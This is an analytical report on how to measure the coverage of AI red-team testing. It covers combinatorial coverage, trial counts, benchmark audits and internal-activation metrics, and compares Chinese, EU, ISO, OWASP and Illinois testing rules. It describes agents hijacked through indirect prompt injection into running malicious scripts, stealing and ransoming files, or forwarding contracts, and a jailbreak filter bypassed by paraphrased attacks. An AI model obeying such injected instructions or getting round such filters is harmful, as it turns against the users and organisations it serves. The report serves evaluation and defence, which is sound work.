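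The case for testing only pairs of settings comes from ordinary software, where the number of additional faults drops quickly once three or more settings must coincide to trigger them. Smaller test sets can also do well there. In a study that Kuhn and colleagues cite, of five programs with 128 planted faults, changing one value at a time found as many faults as a pairwise set. It is uncertain whether the same holds for AI systems. An assistant might resist role-play in text, images in general and most requests for payment, but still make a payment when the role-play is in an image. Only one of the 120 possible combinations exposes that weakness, and a pairwise set of 30 tests has a one-in-four chance of including it.

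These measures describe the inputs, so a tester can calculate them without seeing the code or running any tests. Code coverage describes which parts of a program the tests executed. Neither kind of measure can replace the other. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, point out that combinations of inputs can remain untested even when the tests have followed every path through the code. They describe a spacecraft project with 82 settings and 7,489 tests, which engineers had written without combinations in mind. The tests still included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of settings. A large AI test suite may have lower coverage, because adding thousands of jailbreaks typed into a chat box does not increase coverage of images or payments.

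### How many attempts a cell needs

So far, a cell has counted as covered after one attempt. But an attack that fails once may succeed the next time, so a claim about failure rates requires many attempts. Kaur's figure of 299 trials comes from the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials at a 1% failure rate, which is 0.99ⁿ and drops below 5% at *n* = 299. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in each of the 120 cells is below 1%, the tester needs 120 × 299 = 35,880 trials, all without a failure. The 30 tests of the pairwise set would need 8,970 trials.

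Even 35,880 trials are too few to support a claim about all the cells at once. A cell with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing, so if every cell were that bad, about six of the 120 would pass anyway. To be 95% confident that no such cell has passed, testers can apply a standard correction that divides the permitted 5% error among the cells, which raises the requirement to 775 trials per cell, or 93,000 in all.

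Good systems also often fail under this rule. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A developer with many such cells will see some of them fail and will be tempted to rerun the trials until they pass, which invalidates the result. It is better to fix the number of trials in advance and allow for some failures. Allowing one failure requires 473 trials per cell to support the same claim.

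Spreading 299 trials at random over the whole grid takes much less testing, but the result applies only to the average failure rate. One cell makes up 0.83% of the grid, so the assistant could fail every attack in that cell and still have an average failure rate below 1%. There is also an 8% chance that none of the trials would land in that cell.

The calculation also has a more basic limit, which extra trials cannot remove. It assumes that each trial is a random draw from a fixed source of attacks, so the bound applies only to that source. A tester who sends the same email 299 times learns only about that email, and if a program writes the 299 emails from ten templates, she learns only about emails that this program would write. Even a random draw can miss a rare attack that always works. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 equally likely wordings, one of which always succeeds. The failure rate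 is 0.1%, so the cell will probably pass, but an attacker doesn't choose at random and will succeed every time once he finds that wording.

In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been close to 100%. This means that in some cases the attack succeeded easily, while in others it failed all 25 times. Repeating an attack mostly measures the randomness in the model's answers, so the tester also has to vary the attacks to learn about a cell.

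### Breadth and strength

Coverage measures how many different things a tester tried, not how much effort went into them. In CAISI's tests, greater effort raised the success rate from 11% with the old attack to 81% with the new one. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random subset of the AgentDojo benchmark's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside.

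Most grids would put both attacks in the same cells, because both used indirect prompt injection through text in a simulated office. A developer who tested with the old attack would report the same coverage as one who tested with the new attack, although the second would know that her agent was highly vulnerable. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, Slack and banking settings, which the red team hadn't used to develop them. Testing one cell with strong attacks can therefore reveal more about the neighbouring cells than testing all of them with weak ones.

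Breadth still matters, because a strong attack on one action may be weak on another. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The script task had a high success rate and serious consequences, while the data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email. The 57% average does not show these large differences in success rate and severity. CAISI also had to add remote code execution, mass data theft and automated phishing to the benchmark before it could test them, and the agent often complied with all three.

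One way to include success in a coverage figure is to count the categories in which an attack worked. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, define technique coverage as the fraction of a taxonomy's classes, techniques and sub-techniques with at least one successful injection. As a formula:

success coverage = categories with at least one successful attack / all categories

A high coverage figure means that the red team has found many different ways in, which is bad news for the developer. A low figure is hard to interpret, since it could come from a robust system or a weak attacker. A category with one success in 10,000 attempts also counts as much as one where every attempt works. Reports therefore need to give the number of attempts and the success rate in each category alongside the figure. *SoK* suggests a simpler measure, which is to count how many of its six construction classes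 a red team has tried instead of how many prompts, but presents this as an idea that still needs a controlled test.

### A covered category that reopens

A category can pass its tests because the developer has fitted a defence to those particular tests. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) presents a small demonstration based on the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for language models. The targets were simulated chatbots that gave fixed responses and contained no model. One had a filter that refused any message matching one of eight patterns taken from well-known jailbreaks.

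On the undefended target, a scanner with 17 probes produced 12 findings of prompt injection and three of leaked system prompts. With the filter in place, it produced none. A developer could have reported two OWASP categories as tested and closed.

Maiorano then assembled 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words.

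| OWASP category | Original templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter's larger drop in effectiveness came before the attacks were paraphrased, although the paper emphasizes the drop caused by paraphrasing. The filter had eliminated every finding from the scanner's probes, but it stopped only a fifth to a quarter of a somewhat larger set of attacks in their original wording. Six probes for prompt injection were too few to reveal this weakness. Even the larger set is small (the 95% interval for the 25% figure runs from 7% to 59%), so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the change.

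The study also showed that a rate limit can be mistaken for a defence against attacks. Another target had no filter but accepted only five requests a second from any one address. The scanner sent its probes faster than that, so the target rejected most of them, and the findings for prompt injection, leaked prompts and sensitive information all fell to zero. Early measurements on the larger set suggested that this target blocked 98% to 100% of attacks, but it blocked none when Maiorano slowed the requests down. A coverage figure should therefore count only attempts that reached the part of the system under test.

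The last comparison put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter, and the block rates did not change. This is weak evidence that the model's own safety training added nothing, because the test counted a message as blocked if the reply contained a fixed refusal phrase or an error code. It would probably have missed a refusal worded differently.

The study covers five of the ten OWASP categories. The other five, including poisoned training data and supply-chain flaws, need a different kind of target, so a scan like this one can reach at most 50% category coverage, however many probes it contains.

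### An audit of six public benchmarks

Developers often rely on public benchmarks, so gaps in those benchmarks become gaps in many products' tests. The largest attempt to map these gaps is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues used the model Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 932 papers on attacks against language models for every named attack that works on a finished model. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. They added 106 of these types from their own reasoning about threats, having found no examples in the papers.

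The attack types are then sorted into a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, an established checklist of threats to software. Each technique gets around a particular defence. Obfuscation, for example, defeats input filters, and persuasion defeats safety training. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell, and letters mark the cells that each benchmark tests: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

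| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Availability | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench tests only partly, they cover four, or 17%. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no cells, because they test ways of getting past safety training that HarmBench already includes.

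The same tests have a coverage of about 80% when each cell is weighted by its number of attack types. As the table shows, the six covered cells hold 409 of the 507 types, nearly all of them in the top row, where researchers have concentrated. Iyer and colleagues prefer the unweighted figure of 25%, because a cell with few known attacks may be neglected rather than safe. The weights also change with research interests. Attacks on safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, as interest in agents grew.

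The 80% figure is also less robust than the 25% figure. Weighted coverage drops to 55% if the two partly tested cells are left out. The measure also counts every attack type in a cell as covered once a benchmark tests any of them, so 80% is the share of types that fall in cells with at least one tested type. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, and the four cells it touches contain 364 types, so it can have tested at most about 5% of the types it is counted as covering.

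### Two problems in the audit's tables

In the paper's table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, which contradicts the paper's repeated statement that its three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two. The total of six cells is still correct, but the claim that no benchmark provides a check on another is wrong, since a developer can compare results from InjecAgent and AgentDojo for the same kinds of attack.

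The other problem is that the cell for stealing information by indirect injection holds no attack types, and the paper describes it as absent from the literature, even though both agent benchmarks cover it. InjecAgent alone has 32 data-stealing attacks, each combined with 17 user requests. Iyer and colleagues probably used different rules to classify benchmarks and attack types. They put the agent benchmarks in rows by the attacker's goal, but tended to put attack types that need the model to take an action under "system and tools". With one rule for both, the benchmarks would cover five cells, or 21%.

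The change to the total is small, but it shows how a weight can go wrong. The office email belongs in this cell if the attacker's goal decides the row. If cells are weighted by known attacks, this one has a weight of zero, so a developer could skip it without lowering the coverage score.

### Attacks on cost and speed

None of the six benchmarks tests the attacks in the bottom row, which aim to make a system slow, expensive or useless. One published attack of this kind made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) while their answers stayed correct. Another cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute.

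Adding such prompts to the existing benchmarks would not help, because those benchmarks check whether an answer or action is harmful. A correct answer that costs 46 times too much would pass. The tester has to record tokens, time and cost, so a cell can remain untested because either the attacks or the tools to measure their effects are missing.

A developer of a hosted model would have to decide attack by attack what to exclude from the column for model internals. Some attacks in the column alter a model's calculations while it runs, which an outsider cannot do to a hosted model. Others need only text, such as a prefix that causes a routing program to send easy questions to an expensive model. If she dropped the whole column, she could report six cells out of 20, or 30%, but she would also exclude the text-only attacks.

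### Names and agreement

Counting attacks requires knowing when two of them are the same. Iyer and colleagues found GCG, a method that searches automatically for strings of characters that break a model's refusals, under 29 different names in 376 papers. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names. A developer who assembled her tests from the literature could run the same attack several times and count it as several attacks. It is just as easy to count different attacks as one. Sixty of the 507 types are catch-alls that each include at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for altered images, includes 126, yet testing a single altered image would be enough to count the type as covered.

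Two experts independently classified 115 of the attacks. They chose the same cell in 86.1% of cases (a kappa of 0.84) and the same attack type in 70.4% (0.70), so coverage by cell is more reliable than coverage by type. They agreed least about the cell for attacks on information (they disagreed on 6 of 15) and availability (4 of 15), where the benchmarks have most of their gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks and agreed with Gemini on the target for 94.5%, on the cell for 80.5% and on the type for 63%.

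Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks in the grid separately from the attacks, by reading the benchmarks' documentation, and the 25% figure depends on that step. They present this as a strength because errors by the model cannot affect it. But the agreement figures apply only to the attacks, and the cell with no attack types suggests that a second reader might have placed some benchmarks differently.

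The collection of papers is also incomplete. It contained only eight of the 26 attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the techniques from the other 18 had entered the taxonomy through papers that mention them. The audit also excludes attacks on training, which none of the six benchmarks tests, so including them would lower the coverage further.

### Gaps inside a covered cell

A benchmark can cover a cell and still miss most of what goes wrong there. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for such gaps by turning a benchmark into a set of rules. For each test that an agent fails, a language model writes a specific rule that would have prevented the failure, such as a requirement to confirm the recipient before a transfer. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together prevent every failure in the benchmark, and add them to the agent's instructions.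 They then generate new test cases with the same tools and count the failures that remain:

uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe under all the rules / all new cases

Two failures count as the same if one rule prevents both. This avoids arguments about whether two attacks look alike. Across three benchmarks and 12 simulated environments, more than 20% of the new cases were still unsafe. Most involved no attacker. For example, a user might give an ambiguous instruction, and the agent would pick one of several matching accounts without asking.

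The 20% depends as much on the new cases as on the benchmark. The program that generates the cases is designed to find failures, so a better program would give a higher rate for the same benchmark. An agent may also have a suitable rule and not follow it, and the method still counts that failure as a gap in the benchmark. This is more likely with small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which the main experiments used. Chen and colleagues claim only a relative measure, because nobody can list every unsafe interaction. Like any other count, this one leaves out kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

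### Coverage inside the model

All these measures depend on someone's list of attacks or test cases. Researchers have also tried to avoid lists by measuring how much of the model the tests activate, much as code coverage measures how many lines of a program the tests run. The original measure, neuron coverage, is the share of *neurons*, the model's small units of calculation, that at least one test activates above some threshold.

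Neuron coverage works badly for language models. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) found that an ordinary set of harmful prompts already reached at least 99% coverage on average, leaving better tests almost nothing to add. More elaborate versions, such as counting distinct patterns of active neurons, leave room for improvement, but their scores rise with any change of subject, since even a request for a recipe activates new neurons.

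RACC measures only the parts of the model's activity that relate to safety. It works in three steps.

1. The tester runs about 100 harmful prompts through the model and records its *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions in which these lists vary most. Some of them match recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.
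2. She runs the test prompts and measures how far each one moves the model along each direction.
3. She calculates six kinds of coverage from these measurements.

The simplest of the six is a direct counterpart of neuron coverage:

safety feature coverage = directions that at least one test activates strongly / all directions

Two others also treat the directions separately. One counts the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and the other divides each direction into ten levels of intensity and counts the levels reached. The remaining three concern combinations. One counts pairs of directions that are active together, which is the internal equivalent of pairwise coverage. Another counts the groups of similar prompts that the tests have reached, and the last counts the groups for which the tests include an unusual case far from the centre.

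To check whether RACC increases for the right kinds of prompt, Wei and colleagues added different kinds to a basic test set and recorded how much coverage rose. The table gives averages over three open models and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
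| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 12.9% |

The neuron measures rise most when harmless questions are added to a safety test. RACC puts the four kinds of prompt in a sensible order, although on ORBench rephrased copies still raise its score more than half as much as new prompts do. RACC also responds to variety. Increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten in a set of 100 prompts raised RACC by 52% and the neuron measures by 1%. In a pool where half the prompts were rephrased or harmless, 70% of the half that RACC ranked highest were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures and an expected 50% for random selection.

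RACC still depends on a list, however, because its 64 directions come from the harmful prompts that the tester chose at the start. When Wei and colleagues chose these from two categories of harm and then tested with prompts from two others, coverage was 25% lower than with prompts from the original two. This proves, as they say, that RACC measures particular concepts. It also means that if a tester leaves a category out of the starting set, testing it later will add little to the measured coverage, and the tester will get no warning that it is missing.

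On Qwen 2.5, one of the models, two of the six measures have the same problem as neuron coverage, because they were already at 99% or 100% before anyone added a prompt. The prompt that raised the measure of pairs the most was hardly an attack. It asked how to protect user data from hackers, and it activated 24 directions at once, which makes 276 pairs.

The tests used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading models. RACC needs access to hidden states, so developers can apply it to their own models, but outside auditors with only the public interface cannot. It also covers harmful requests rather than harmful actions, so it would probably miss much of the risk from a hidden instruction telling an assistant to forward a contract. Such an instruction resembles ordinary office work and would probably activate few of the directions defined by prompts about weapons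 and self-harm.

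## What existing standards and laws require testers to cover

Developers can choose the coverage measure that makes their product look best unless a customer, a standard or a law requires a particular one. Standards and laws differ in whether they name the categories to test, set a minimum number of tests, set a pass mark and specify when to test again. A Chinese national standard does all four. European and American laws leave most of the detail to the developer or to standards that committees are still writing.

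The Chinese standard contains many numbers but requires little adversarial testing. Most of the numbers concern either the training data or a chatbot's answers to questions. The pass marks do not cover an agent's actions, so an assistant that forwarded a contract to a stranger and then wrote a good summary could pass.

### China's national standard

GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their official filing and registration. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

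The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" (8) | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | 50 |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 50 |
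| Commercial violations (5) | Infringement of intellectual property; breach of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations | 20 |
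| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user | 20 |

These categories describe what an answer contains and whom it could hurt, not how anyone got the model to write it. Four of the 31 are catch-all "other" categories.

The assessor must first build a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the assessor can choose where to put the remaining 870. The bank must cover every type of output the service produces and every language it supports, and the assessor must update it at least once a month.

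The tester then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the model's answers. She also draws at least 1,000 for automatic checks, such as keyword searches and classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The rule applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so the public may see a smaller share of bad answers than the 10% the rule allows.

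Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the first 17 risks. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. Without the second bank, a model that refused everything would do very well.

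The 90% mark is an average across all categories, so a model can pass while failing some of them entirely. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, with 50 each on separatism, ethnic hatred and age discrimination. A model that fails all 150 of these but answers everything else safely has a failure rate of 7.5% and will almost certainly pass. The smaller categories also provide little evidence on their own. A risk with 20 questions contributes about ten answers to each sample, and even if all ten are safe, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

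The minimums apply to each risk, not to each combination of risk, output type and language. A service that produces text, images, audio and video in two languages has 248 combinations (31 risks × 4 output types × 2 languages), so an assessor who spreads 2,000 questions evenly would ask about eight for each. The rule also covers output but not input, so an assessor could test a chatbot that accepts photographs using only typed questions.

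The standard also addresses attacks elsewhere, but sets no numerical requirements for them. Providers must monitor inputs continuously to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and must regularly inspect the model for backdoors. The assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, and doesn't have to carry out any attacks. Her question bank may include jailbreaks, but the standard doesn't require any. In the office case, forwarding the contract could count as disclosing trade secrets, one of the 31 risks, but an assessor who judges generated content would see only the summary.

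It is unclear how binding the numbers are. The 90% mark is in the main text, while the list of risks, the size of the banks and the sampling rules are in appendices "for reference". A provider could argue that it may use a smaller bank, although the main text refers to the appendices for what the mark means and how to test it. The main text also requires providers to have a mechanism for reassessing the model after "important" updates, but the standard's list of definitions does not include "important". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, notes that competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry make it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

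### A scoring method from 2024

The World Digital Technology Academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) comes closer to an adversarial testing standard. It is the academy's own norm, not a national or ISO standard, so developers have to follow it only if a contract or regulator requires it. All 17 lead authors worked at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that later helped draft GB/T 45654. The working group's co-chairs included people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

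The method sorts attacks into four levels by how much the attacker knows, which is also one of NIST's axes. The table shows the method's example weights for combining the results.

| Level | What the attacker has | Typical attack | Minimum samples | Weight, closed model | Weight, open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, random | Nothing special | Ordinary questions put in different ways | 450 | 40% | 40% |
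| L2, blind-box | General knowledge of attacks | Role play, false premises, disguised requests | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| L3, black-box | Open models to practise on, or the target's replies | Attacks that worked on another model, or that a program rewrites after each reply | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| L4, white-box | The model's parameters | Text calculated to make a harmful answer more likely | 100, where the parameters are available | 0% | 10% |

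The overall attack success rate is the weighted average of the rates at each level, and the score is 100 minus that rate. A score of 90 or more is "Outstanding", 80 to 90 is "Good", 60 to 80 is "Qualified", and below 60 is "Normal". The scheme has no failing grade, so a model would be rated "Normal" even if every attack succeeded.

The weights favour models that resist easy attacks. Suppose a closed model resists every L1 and L2 attack but fails against 45% of L3 attacks. Its overall rate is 0.20 × 45% = 9%, so it scores 91 and counts as "Outstanding", although an attacker who can rewrite a prompt after seeing the reply will succeed almost half the time. Testers also record how often the model declines to answer, but this figure does not affect the score, so a model that refused every request would score 100.

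The method's sample sizes are too small for the precision it requires, which is an error of no more than 20% of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. It gives 1% to 10% as the typical range for attack success rates, and its table requires 7,069 samples for a rate of 1% and 643 for a rate of 10%. The minimum of 1,000 samples is enough only for rates of about 7% or more. For L3 alone, 100 samples are enough only if at least about 40% of the attacks succeed. If five out of 100 succeed, the true rate could be between about 2% and 11%.

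Even the table's sample sizes are too small for 95% confidence. They correspond to a confidence level of about 91%, while the usual formula for 95% gives about 9,500 samples for a rate of 1%.

The academy declined to set a single list of risks because laws, cultures and uses differ from place to place. Its appendix gives only examples, and testers are supposed to go beyond them. But the test procedure counts an attack as successful if the answer violates the standards "specified in the appendix". Two testers could therefore score identical answers differently, depending on whether they take this wording literally or follow the rest of the document and count harms that the appendix leaves out.

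The method has no rule on retesting. It also has no category for the route an attack takes, because the tester feeds every sample directly to the model. This is a reasonable way to test a model on its own, but it would not show whether an assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

### The ISO/IEC testing series

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), Technical Specification TS 42119-2, has testers choose their techniques according to the risks of the system and its development.

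The preview of the final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2025, lists clauses on identifying risks and choosing test techniques, followed by separate clauses on "common" and "specialist" test coverage measures. An annex contains an example risk assessment. The preview gives no minimum number of tests or pass mark, and the full text is unlikely to set one figure for all systems because its method adapts the tests to each system's risks. The full text costs 159 Swiss francs, so a buyer who receives a claim of conformity has to pay to find out which coverage measures the claim might involve.

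Under this approach, a good risk assessment of the office assistant would mention that strangers can send it text, so the tester would attack it by email. A poor assessment might mention only rude or inaccurate answers. Testers working from these two assessments could both follow the process carefully and document their work well, yet run very different tests.

A separate document on red teaming might reduce that difference. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover how to identify risks and "attack vectors", plan and conduct red-team exercises, and report findings, for all types of AI system. Because it will offer "technology-agnostic guidance", it cannot require anyone to run a particular attack and will probably contain little about any particular input modality or action type.

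Progress has been slow. The committee registered the project on 15 April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards institute DIN still listed it as an approved work item in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is devoted to generative systems and is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but the project was still at the same early stage as Part 7, on which it builds. Part 8 covers quality, including safety, and lists red teaming among its methods. It applies only to systems that take text and produce text, which excludes images and speech. This scope is also a poor fit for agents, whose most dangerous output may be a command to a tool.

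### EU law and its unfinished standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Neither article sets a number of tests or a pass mark.

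The high-risk duty does not apply yet, so the duty on general-purpose models is the one that matters now. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. ComplexDiscovery gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside regulated products. It also reports that the amendment did not change the start of the AI Office's full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

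The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet that duty. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide in advance when they will re-evaluate a model. The break-in at Hugging Face would come under loss of control or cyber offence. The forwarded contract would probably come under none of the four, and an ordinary office assistant is unlikely to count as a high-risk system either.

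For high-risk systems, the EU expects harmonised standards to explain what "appropriate" means. The most relevant draft is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. By the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers measures against five kinds of problem:

- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of ready-made components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or evasion)
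- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

This list closely follows Article 15 and, like it, applies only "where appropriate". It mixes techniques, an attacker's goal and a weakness. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, although an injected instruction is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. According to the summary, the standard will include "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. If the finished standard contains them, auditors will have criteria to check against that the law does not provide.

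Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, released the draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. Comments closed in Lithuania on 14 July and a formal vote comes next, according to the Lithuanian standards body's record of the project. After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews whether it reflects the law, as described in the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only then can the standard give companies a presumption of conformity.

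Work on robustness is further behind. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record from the Serbian standards institute, shows an earlier plan to treat accuracy and robustness together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate robustness project starting on 4 August 2026, which leaves the committee 16 months to finish before the first high-risk duties apply. A draft on risk management is at a later stage. German comments on it closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

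According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the only harmonised standard that companies can rely on so far is EN 18286, on quality management, which became applicable on 14 October 2026. Companies can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for how they organise their testing, but none yet specifies which attacks to test.

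### A hazard benchmark and a red-teaming manual

Developers who want categories today often take them from outside the formal standards. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, sorts harmful answers into 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content, and unqualified specialist advice.

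The AILuminate list overlaps with China's on privacy, defamation, intellectual property and hatred. AILuminate has no categories for subversion or damage to the national image, but it has separate ones for weapons of mass destruction and the sexual exploitation of children, which would come under broader headings in China's list. A model could therefore do well on one list and badly on the other without the tests contradicting each other.

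AILuminate gives a model one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Every grade except "Excellent" depends on how the model's rate of harmful answers compares with that of a set of reference models. This makes it easy to compare products, but a "Good" grade partly reflects how safe other models were at the time. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. That protection is missing when an assessor writes her own question bank under the Chinese standard. The first version of AILuminate used only single text prompts, and its hazard categories, like the risks in the Chinese standard, cover a model's answers but not its actions.

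The security community's newest document, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, covers models, applications, multimodal interfaces and agents. It divides a red-team exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

These eight phases describe a tester's work, so completing them all doesn't show how many attacks she tried. But two of them would help with gaps that the other documents leave. Mapping the attack surface should produce a list of the channels by which text and images reach the system, including email. The persistence phase should lead the tester to check whether an attack survives into later sessions, as corrupted memory does. OWASP presents the manual as practical guidance and promises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes in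 its summary, but the summary gives no minimum number of tests or pass mark.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to have an independent audit every year. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later.

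Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would therefore be less than 0.2% of the preceding year's revenue for any developer that needs an audit.

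Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from self-reported compliance, which California and New York still use. The auditor's ability to verify compliance depends on what the developer has promised. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address subjects including risk assessment, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the risks of using a model internally.

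The law thus lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the details to the developer. One company might promise to test 10,000 attacks through six channels while another promises "appropriate red teaming". An auditor could find that both had kept their promises, but the first would have run a greater risk of a violation by promising more. Audits do make it harder for a company to publish a demanding framework and then ignore it, but they are unlikely to reveal attacks that the framework never mentions. The law's limit to catastrophic risk would also exclude nearly every AI office assistant.

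Illinois is more specific about timing than content. Developers must update the framework every year and publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model.

### How the documents compare

| Document | Categories | Minimum number of tests | Pass mark | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 risks in generated content | Bank of 2,000 questions; at least 1,000 for each check | 90% safe answers; separate marks for refusals | After important updates |
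| World Digital Technology Academy, 2024 | Four levels of attack; risks left open | 1,000 samples | Four score bands, none a fail | No rule |
| ISO/IEC, TS 42119-2 | Follow from a risk assessment | None in the preview | None in the preview | None in the preview |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, with draft prEN 18282 | Five kinds of attack or flaw | None in the law | "Appropriate" level | Level must hold throughout the life cycle |
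| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Four systemic risks | None in the law | Developer's own criteria | At points the developer sets |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | 12 hazards | The benchmark's own set of prompts | Five grades, mostly relative | No duty |
| OWASP, red teaming manual | Eight phases of work | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks, in the developer's framework | Left to the developer | Compliance with the law, including the framework | Audit every year from 2028 |

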